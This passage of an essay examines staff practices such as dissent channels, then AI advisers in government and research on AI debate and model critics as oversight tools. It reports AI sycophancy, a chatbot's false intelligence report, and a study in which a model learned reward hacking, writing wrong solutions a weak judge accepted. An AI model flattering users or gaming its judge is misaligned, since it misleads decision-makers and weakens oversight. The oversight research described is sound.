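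Pressure matters most when it affects promotions. According to a Politico report summarised by AlterNet, the promotion system now considers whether officials have shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals, and many diplomats are afraid to voice even basic disagreements. In October 2026, The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, cited news reports that candidates for promotion had been asked whom they voted for in the last three presidential elections, and that only Trump voters were eligible (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The State Department denies this, but even a false report could discourage dissent if diplomats believe it.

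The written protections for the Dissent Channel may therefore be intact even though the secretary learns much less from it than before. If no messages arrive in 2027, he should not conclude that his diplomats agree with him.

### How often dissent changed policy, and how often it was right

The Congressional Research Service examined the few dissent messages that are public and concluded that they may rarely affect foreign policy. Its one exception is a 1992 message protesting American inaction in Bosnia. Some people credit it with contributing to the Dayton peace agreement, but the agreement came three years later, after much else had happened.

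Berndt and Holzer are more positive. They say that messages have prompted policy reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. These smaller effects are plausible, and outsiders would easily miss them. But the recent messages are classified, so outsiders cannot check these claims, and Holzer is judging a channel she helped to run.

Even when dissent appears to succeed, its effect can be hard to establish. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes wrote that the department's division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan was confusing. His message reached the secretary, and according to AFSA it led the department to rethink its approach. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special office that Holmes had criticised, and the Trump administration closed it. The message may have prompted the closure, or the office may already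 have been likely to close.

Events have proved some dissenters right, but in other cases nobody can tell. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, and members of his staff condemned US support for Pakistan's government during mass killings in East Pakistan. They predicted that a new nation would emerge, and Bangladesh became independent that December. Nixon kept his policy and had Blood reassigned. In July 2021 diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse, and it fell a month later. Fifty-one diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government in 2016. The United States did not follow their advice at the time, so nobody knows whether it would have shortened the war or widened it.

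A dissenter can be right on one point and wrong on another. The State Department's intelligence bureau, for example, was right about Iraq's nuclear weapons but wrong about its biological weapons.

Counting a dissent channel's famous successes is misleading, as with the Israeli unit's warnings, because false alarms seldom become famous. Berndt and Holzer call some of the early messages prescient but do not say how many were mistaken. Counting policy changes is also misleading. A secretary may change policy by following bad advice, and one who reads a weak objection and rejects it has used the channel properly.

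The number of messages is just as hard to interpret. Diplomats sent a record 33 in 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged dissent, though Purcell alone wrote quite a few of them. By 1982, under Ronald Reagan, the number had fallen to about five. Low use may mean that staff are afraid, but it may also mean that they can disagree openly in meetings, as some former senior officials told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach.

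Historians could settle part of this. The department has released many dissent messages, all at least 35 years old, with the planning staff's replies. Where a message and its reply contain different predictions about the same country, historians could record which came true. That would show whether secretaries should have listened to dissenters more often, at least on the questions that somebody was willing to raise.

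## What changes when the adviser is an AI system

Most staff practices, including dissent channels, depend on what people want and fear. Lerch's staff officer checks his work because he stakes his reputation on it, and a diplomat's objection carries weight partly because sending it may hurt her career. AI systems now do some of the work of such staff, but they have no careers to lose.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst reported to the US military that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false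 intelligence report* (2026). Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked harder at the report and found that a chatbot had contributed to it, according to a long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false".

The commanders had received what looked like an ordinary report from an American analyst, so they had no obvious reason to ask about a chatbot. Somebody did check in time, and one near miss isn't enough to tell whether analysts make more mistakes with chatbots than without them. Curveball misled the agencies without AI. But in both cases, people far from the evidence were preparing to act on a claim that nobody closer to the evidence had tested.

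### From drafting aid to cabinet adviser

The CIA had an internal chatbot for searching public sources by 2024, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024). In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025, when it had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part. Ellis's remarks in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* don't make clear whether a human took part or what the report was about.

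Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into its analysts' software. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having them help draft key judgments. A key judgment is the sentence a president is most likely to read and act on, and choosing its wording means deciding how likely something is and what to leave out.

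The US National Security Agency also wants AI to help its analysts search huge stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). About 1.5 million Pentagon workers use a service called GenAI.mil, and Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Members of Congress depend on those reports much as an executive depends on a briefing.

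The United Arab Emirates government announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. In September 2026 the cabinet adopted a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and recommend what to do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The prime minister said he wanted "faster and more accurate decisions". Checking whether decisions become more accurate will require a record of what the advisers predicted.

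Some leaders consult a chatbot themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he uses AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). An executive who consults a chatbot directly bypasses the analysts and reviewers who might catch a mistake.

### Telling the reader that AI was involved

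The main AI rules for US intelligence agencies are in ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025, with minor later amendments). The directive makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations. Agencies must keep their AI systems auditable and audit them periodically, list their models in a shared register, and watch for unexpected changes in performance. Where relevant, they must design systems so that staff can still follow the analytic standards and sourcing rules.

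The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the information they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect a source. A larger gap is that the directive exempts ordinary chatbots from almost all its rules, including the one on notices, if they are free to the public, unmodified, and used lawfully on the terms available to everyone. An analyst could therefore paste text from the least controlled kind of tool into a draft without having to tell the reader.

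The December 2024 standard on citing public and commercially available information may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk reports that it sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and AI services, including chatbots. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* identifies the standard as ICS 206-01.

Notices that AI was used will be less useful to an executive as AI spreads, because if nearly every paper carries one, it can't help her decide which paper to question. She would learn more from a note identifying which judgments came from a model and who checked them against the original evidence. For the Chinese ship, such a note would have shown that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot, and someone could have called a nuclear engineer before any planes took off.

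### What staff practices assume about advisers

Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as leaders' delegation of both observing and interpreting. When analysts use AI, they delegate some of the interpreting again. The practices that make the original delegation safer assume certain things about the adviser:

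| Assumption | Practices that rely on it |
|---|---|
| He fears for his reputation | Completed staff work, murder boards |
| His errors are independent of other advisers' errors | Competing advisers, averaging estimates |
| He remembers what he advised before | Explaining changes of view, track records |
| He can report his reasons | Analytic standards, questioning by the executive |
| He may fear reprisal | Dissent channels |

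None of these assumptions holds perfectly for people. Human advisers copy one another, forget, and invent reasons for their advice afterwards. But each assumption fails differently for an AI system, and some of those failures help the executive.

### Nothing to lose

A model has no career at stake when it gives bad advice. Its developer's reputation may suffer, but the developer sells answers to millions of questions and will hardly notice one poor briefing. An executive therefore can't infer from a model's confident paragraph that anyone was willing to be blamed for it. The US directive addresses this by holding a person accountable, which works only if that person has the time and knowledge to check what they sign.

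Hesitation in a human adviser is often a useful warning, which is why Powell listened for phrases such as "as best I can tell". An AI model may leave such phrases out only because of its usual style. In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026), a senior CIA analyst, tested a leading model as a writing aid by having it compare a 1960 article about computers with current debates about AI. Malphurs found the drafts useful but "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty". They also made everything seem a little more complete than it was. This is one writer's experience with one task.

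A model can tell a president that his war is going badly without risking its job or retaliation from colleagues, which ought to be an advantage. But it also risks nothing by raising unfounded objections, and a model asked for problems with a plan will normally supply some whether or not the plan is sound. The fact that it objects is therefore as uninformative as an objection from a review team that opposes everything. An executive needs to know how often the same model finds equally serious faults in plans that later succeed.

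The company behind the model can still lose government business. In early 2026 Anthropic declined to relax restrictions that kept its models from being used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary then designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, as Defense One reports. Anthropic has challenged the move in court. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not about their advice. But a developer that depends on government contracts could have a similar reason to avoid annoying readers with its model's advice, and it could make the model more agreeable without any official seeing the change.

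### Agreement with whatever is put to it

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model trained this way can learn to support the view a user has revealed, a fault researchers call sycophancy. An executive reveals a view by typing, "I'm inclined to buy the ambulances. Is that sensible?" Human staff also tend to support the boss's view, but they usually have to guess what it is.

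A related weakness, accepting claims too readily, appears even when the user has no stake in the answer. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in the Rutgers Business Review, describes a test in which versions of ChatGPT had to predict whether research had supported various hypotheses. The latest version tested, GPT-5 Mini, was right about 80 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent after correcting for guessing. But on hypotheses that the research had not supported, ChatGPT was right only 13.6 per cent of the time in 2024 and about 16 per cent in the later test, because it predicted that almost every hypothesis had been supported.

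The correction for guessing overstates the model's skill here because it assumes that a guesser picks yes or no at random with equal probability. If the model was right about 80 per cent of the time overall but only 16 per cent of the time on unsupported hypotheses, at least 76 per cent of the hypotheses must have been supported. Always answering yes would therefore have scored at least 76 per cent, which is at most four percentage points below the model's score.

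GPT-5 Mini is a small model and no longer recent, and a stronger model might do much better. Saying yes also doesn't prove that a model is sycophantic, because yes is usually the right answer when most published hypotheses succeed. But the plans that staff bring to an executive are also mostly ones that somebody believes in, and she needs help identifying the few that will fail. An adviser that approves nearly every plan can score well overall and still be useless for finding those few.

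She can reduce the problem by changing the question. She can ask one copy of the model how likely a plan is to succeed and another how likely it is to fail, as she could with two human advisers. She can also ask which of two plans is better without revealing which is hers, because a model with a general tendency to approve must still choose between them.

### Thirty-two advisers and one mistake

An executive who doubts one model may ask several. Goldman's argument about agreement applies especially here, because the models may have been trained on much of the same text and may have been given the same file. Copies of one model are not separate experts, even if their instructions give them different job titles.

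If 32 advisers each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a fault in their shared material misleads all of them on 15 per cent of questions, and that they make only occasional, independent errors on the rest. Each adviser can still be right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority will be right only about 85 per cent of the time, and adding another thousand advisers would not help.

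Although the Emirati cabinet's 32 advisers specialise in different subjects, they all draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Approval should keep out much unreliable information. But the same wrong figure from an approved source could enter the financial, economic and social assessments of a proposal, and ministers might mistake the consistency of the three assessments for confirmation.

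Using models from different developers should help to some extent. Ellis said that the CIA wants several suppliers, although his reason was to avoid depending on "the whims of a single company". To find out how independent the models are, an agency has to give them questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 per cent of the questions, and their agreement should raise the executive's confidence in an answer from 80 to 94 per cent. If both are wrong on 12 per cent, their agreement should raise it only to 86 per cent.

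### Memory and reasons

A chatbot does not normally recall last month's advice unless its software stores the advice and supplies it again. It therefore has no old judgment to defend out of pride, as human advisers often do. But it may also reverse its advice without detecting the change, which the US standards require analysts to explain. Designers can supply the missing memory. According to tbreak, the Emirati system connects each new topic to relevant past cabinet decisions.

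A developer can replace a model overnight under the same product name, whereas a human adviser changes gradually. The executive would then be relying on a track record that partly belongs to the previous model. The US directive requires agencies to give 30 days' notice of expected changes to a system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. An executive should have her staff repeat a fixed set of test questions after every update, because a model that is better on average may be worse on the subject she cares about.

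Stated reasons are harder to deal with. A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and it may not mention what determined the answer. The same is true of the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering, although this is often informative. People also give false accounts of their own reasons, but an executive can ask a human analyst's colleagues what he read and when he changed his mind, and she usually has some sense of what might have swayed him.

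Changing a model's input is a better test of its advice than asking for its reasons. Suppose staff give a model the Norland file 20 times, and on average it puts the chance of the strait closing at about 40 per cent. They then add one line saying that the minister expects a closure, and the average rises to 60 per cent. If the model's explanations mention only the mines and the port official, they omit the cause of the increase. A minister who read one of them would find a sensible argument based on real evidence, and could not tell that her own opinion had raised the estimate.

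### Executives who asked a chatbot

Even honest and well-reasoned text can do harm if readers trust it too much. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested this on nearly 300 managers and executives. They showed participants recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half the participants could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the others discussed the share with one another.

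Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The researchers' explanations include the chatbot's authoritative voice and the detail in its answers. The executives' ample experience with confident advisers does not seem to have protected them.

The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks because everyone was forecasting the price of the same share over the same month. If Nvidia had soared that month, the optimists would have been right and the discussion groups' forecasts would have been too low. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had already risen so much. A chatbot that projected recent trends forward would therefore have encouraged optimism. The rise in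 confidence is more worrying because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. A chatbot can't predict next month's share price, so consulting one should have left the executives about as unsure as they were before.

The comparison also suggests an easy precaution. An executive who has consulted a model can talk to a few informed people before she decides, preferably people who have not used the same model.

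### Experiments that no human adviser would sit through

Staff can run an AI adviser again under different conditions, which is a great advantage over a human one. They can give a fresh copy of the model a file that leaves out both a given source and the president's wishes, whereas an analyst who has spent a year on a case can't forget either.

In the Iraq case, staff could have given a model the whole file on biological weapons and then the same file without Curveball's reports. If the model's estimate had fallen sharply, they could have told Powell how much depended on one man, whatever the analysts thought of him. They would also have had to remove any reports that repeated Curveball's claims under another name. In the Norland case, staff would have to remove the newspaper story as well as the port official's information. A model may help trace such connections, but only if somebody recorded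 where each item came from. The US directive asks agencies to keep data traceable "to the maximum extent practicable".

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also useful. If it calls a closure likely in 12 runs and unlikely in 8, the executive should know that the answer she received could easily have been the opposite. A stable answer can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake in all 20 runs.

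Staff can also ask a model to argue any side, such as the case for leasing ambulances or the case for buying them. A person given this task might resent it or worry about offending the plan's author, but a model avoids both problems. Nemeth found that people discount an assigned human critic, and readers may also discount a model because they know it would have argued the opposite on request. The executive should look for evidence in the model's case that she can have checked, and ignore how strongly the case is argued.

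Testing on past cases may matter most. A human adviser builds a track record slowly, whereas a model can answer thousands of old questions in a day, enough for testers to measure its calibration and discrimination separately for each region or subject. But a model whose training text included accounts of the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 would be recalling the coup rather than forecasting it. Testers need to use events that happened after the training data ended, and they must keep later reports out of the files they give the model. A good score on past questions is also weak evidence of how the model will perform in a situation unlike any in the test.

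### Why advice is harder to check than a proof

AI systems are most trustworthy where someone can check their work mechanically. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small, well-tested program can check every step. The reader then only needs to make sure that the formal statement matches what she meant, without having to trust the model or follow its reasoning. Testing gives less certainty about software, but a programmer can still run thousands of tests and see whether any fail.

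Advice can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. Whether a ship is carrying nuclear components depends on what is in its hold, and valid reasoning from the manifest cannot settle that. People can score forecasts only later, if at all. Some disagreements are about values, such as how many jobs a minister should give up for cleaner air. A model may be brilliant at mathematics and still advise poorly on these questions, so an executive should not treat its success with proofs as a track record for its briefings.

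During training, developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program. For a briefing, they usually have to rely on the opinions of people or another model, and both may favour a persuasive briefing over a correct one.

Software can still check parts of a briefing, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited report, whether the sums are correct and whether the probabilities of exclusive outcomes total 100 per cent. The CIA's planned comparison of drafts with tradecraft standards is the same kind of check if it looks for a missing source description or an unstated assumption. These checks would save reviewers time, but they would have passed an accurately quoted report from Curveball. A reader who sees that a briefing has cleared 50 automatic checks may forget that none of them tested whether the source was lying.

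### Narrower thinking or fuller records

Critics of rapid adoption fear that generative AI will narrow analysts' thinking before they start writing. An analyst who asks a model to frame a problem starts with the model's list of explanations, and colleagues who ask the same model start with similar lists. The most common interpretation then has an advantage even when an unusual one is correct. Junior analysts may also miss out on the arguments with older colleagues through which they learn to judge evidence. Review panels and devil's advocates would be weaker too, because they would have started from the same explanations as the analysts they were criticising.

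Critics have not shown that analysts who use AI consider fewer explanations than analysts who don't. Their fear is plausible, though, because discussion may not bring back explanations that were lost early, as the hidden-profile experiment with the Munich students suggested. Analysts can also think narrowly without AI. Those who fixed on centrifuges as the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes might have benefited from a tool that kept listing rockets as a possibility.

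Supporters think AI could make analysis easier to inspect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that finished papers usually leave out the hypotheses analysts considered and their doubts about sources. With AI, analysts could record each step quickly and hand over a searchable log. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), in the CIA's journal, goes further and proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time.

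The searchable log would be useful because the RAND reviewers found few traces of structured techniques in finished intelligence. A president won't read it, but an aide could search it for the one source a judgment depends on. It must record what the analyst and the system did, such as which files they opened and which drafts they changed. An account that a model writes afterwards could leave out the real reasons, as its other explanations can. Merging the stages of the work is riskier because the pauses between them give a reviewer time to stop a bad report. In the case of the Chinese ship, the last pause was nearly too short.

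Malphurs takes a middle position that fits the evidence better than enthusiasm or refusal. He thinks AI is strongest at preparatory and comparative work and weakest at deciding what matters and what to omit. He also says that working with it led him to try many more ways of phrasing an idea than he probably would have alone. This counts slightly against the critics, although trying more phrasings is not the same as considering more hypotheses. An agency could keep that benefit and limit the narrowing by having analysts write down their own explanations and a first estimate before they consult a model. The executive could then see the analyst's estimates from before and after, and ask what evidence led to any change.

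## Tests of staff practices on AI advisers

Researchers can ask an AI adviser questions whose answers they know, and then see whether someone who does not know the answers gets them right. These experiments measure accuracy, the third outcome level, which most studies of devil's advocates and analytic standards did not measure. But most of the questions have a short correct answer, and nothing depends on the result. Researchers call the person or model that decides the judge, and in many experiments the judge is a weaker AI model.

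### Two models argue and a judge decides

Debate is the AI version of competing advisers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two models each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One model can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

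Suppose an executive wants the total of 1,024 invoices but has time to check only one. Model A answers $3 million, and model B disputes this. A must then give separate totals for the first and last 512 invoices, which have to add up to $3 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and B picks out which. They split that half the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the executive can read. Irving and colleagues use this method for counting prime numbers.

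They also describe the advantage of having an opponent in mathematical terms. Let H be 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if she does not. A lone adviser facing question q needs only an answer x for which H(q, x) = 1, which may be a clever falsehood. If an opponent can reply, the adviser needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever reply y the opponent chooses. With more turns and perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers she could check without an opponent.

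Debate fails if the judge can't trust the last piece of evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. A debate about Curveball's claims would have failed for the same reason.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that used images instead of language. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

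### Debate against a single persuasive adviser

Later researchers mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions that model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. An executive who receives completed staff work is also in that position.

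In most of the experiments, the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people and 74 per cent after hearing one person. With AI advisers, judges did about equally well, at 78 per cent after a debate and 80 per cent after hearing one adviser. The models of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges could more easily tell when a single one was doing so.

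Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from debate between stronger models. The models had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. People answered 60 per cent of questions correctly without help, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. Model judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a single adviser more persuasive.

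The judges in that experiment mainly lacked information, which the debaters could quote to them. Executives often also lack the skill to evaluate what they hear. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only AI models as judges and included tasks, such as mathematics and logic, in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine tasks, but where nothing was hidden, they did little or no better with debate than without any advice.

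They also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. The judge found it equally convincing whether or not it had chosen correctly. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer.

### Judges who start with opinions

Executives usually have a view before the briefing begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and half of whom doubted it. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two opposed models or a single model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology and made sure that about half of their judges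 began with a false belief about the topic.

| Human judges in | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before one adviser | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

All three experiments favour debate. In the most recent one, debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still not very accurate. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, or 57.6 per cent. With so few judges, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so they may have done no better than chance.

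The comparison also understates how well a single adviser would do, because a good model is right much more than half the time. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the single adviser defended the truth, and in 37 per cent when it defended a falsehood. If those rates held, judges would have been more accurate with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. An executive therefore has most to gain from debate when she doesn't know how reliable a model is on the subject, or knows that it is often wrong.

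A single adviser can also leave its audience too confident. After a debate, the judges' stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. After hearing one adviser, their score was much worse, at 0.335. Carro and colleagues found that confidence after a debate was a useful signal. Of the judges who were at least 85 per cent confident, 75 per cent were right, though only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

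Voting also helped: when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups, the majority was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Groups that then discussed the debate did not become more accurate. An executive could have several aides read a debate separately and vote before discussing it.

### Where debate goes wrong

Rhetorical tricks sway judges even when an opponent can answer them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue over which of two suspects was guilty in short detective mysteries. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening points. Across 369 human judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept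 only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate might show a smaller effect. They also had too few judges to tell which tricks worked.

Length is the easiest of these to control. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated points.

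With the limit, debate improved the training. When the model had no critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. A similar method could help developers who have to train models on opinions about briefings, but so far it has worked on problems with definite answers.

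Weak judges may be unable to follow a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested small models as judges on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
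| The result of the two models trying to settle their disagreement | 62.1% |

After a debate, the judges were right about as often as if they had picked one of the two advisers at random. They did better when the advisers looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers. But the judges contributed little to this improvement, because they accepted the agreed answer more than 99 per cent of the time, including when it was wrong. With a track record showing which adviser was usually better, they could have followed the stronger model in each pair and been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than after either kind of discussion.

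Other model judges have given mixed results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48. An agency that wants to save its executives' time by using a model to judge debates should test that model first.

### Model critics and the faults they miss

A murder board or red cell looks for flaws in one piece of work instead of defending a rival answer. Models can do this cheaply. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI in which model critics caught more programming errors than paid human reviewers. The models also reported some errors that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real errors as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

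A critic can help a judge that knows less than it does, but this depends on both of them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker third, the judge, decided whether it was correct. The critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

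Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so an executive could ask for one independent critique instead of a debate. But someone has to check the critic's claims, so an executive who can't will need an aide who can.

Critics also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The 11 systems together caught 93, because different systems noticed different errors. Running the same model three times did not uncover more.

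All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system asked whether they had left some out. Missing omissions is a serious weakness in a reviewer of briefings. Checking Powell's draft speech for false sentences would not have revealed that a German official had called Curveball a possible fabricator. A critic could have noticed only that the draft didn't say who had met Curveball. An executive can partly make up for this weakness by giving the model a list of what a complete briefing should contain and asking what is missing.

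### Invented faults

The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven concerned planted errors. Many of the others may have been fair criticism of the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 20 computer science papers. The AI raised 139 of the 145 major points that human reviewers had made. It also raised between 4 and 54 points per paper that no human had made, and few executives have time to go through 54 objections.

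Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how often AI reviewers miss real errors and how often they report false ones. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, then had 12 AI systems review both the altered copies and clean ones. The best system in astrophysics found 71 per cent of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81 per cent. On the clean copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. These rates are encouraging, but they exclude comments that were tentative or open to interpretation, and the researchers relied mainly on other AI models to decide which of the remaining comments were wrong.

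Models do worse when they have to accept or reject a whole piece of work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that they rarely missed faults in computer chip designs but routinely rejected correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same pattern with ordinary programs, and found that more detailed instructions could make models report even more faults that did not exist.

Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had a security flaw, even though some had been told to refute the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The maintainers of curl, another program, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-written reports pushed the share they could confirm below 5 per cent.

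A minister can't test a forecast of Norland's intentions the way a programmer tests code, but she can tell the critic to name, for each objection, a checkable fact that would show whether the objection is right. Her staff can then discard objections with no such fact and check the rest.

Reading the same AI critique may also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A result from one paper is weak evidence, but it gives people another reason to write down their own view before reading the AI's.

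### How well models forecast

Forecasting transfers most directly to AI advisers, because the Brier score works the same way for a model as for a person. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, collected scores from ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions about real events. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a figure for the general public. The model scores date from 2024.

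| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown a human crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model without it | 0.136 |

Two hypothetical advisers show the size of these gaps. One who gives every forecast 89 per cent confidence, and is right that often, would score about 0.096. One who does the same at 84 per cent would score about 0.136. An executive would notice the difference over a few hundred forecasts but not over ten.

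Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to whether the best ones now match superforecasters. Anyone choosing an adviser should look for a current score on questions like their own. For some questions, they can also compare the model's forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect even a good forecaster to beat a busy market by only 0.01 to 0.03, so telling skill from luck takes many questions.

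Averaging forecasts seems to improve accuracy for models as it does for people. In a 2024 study, the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people.

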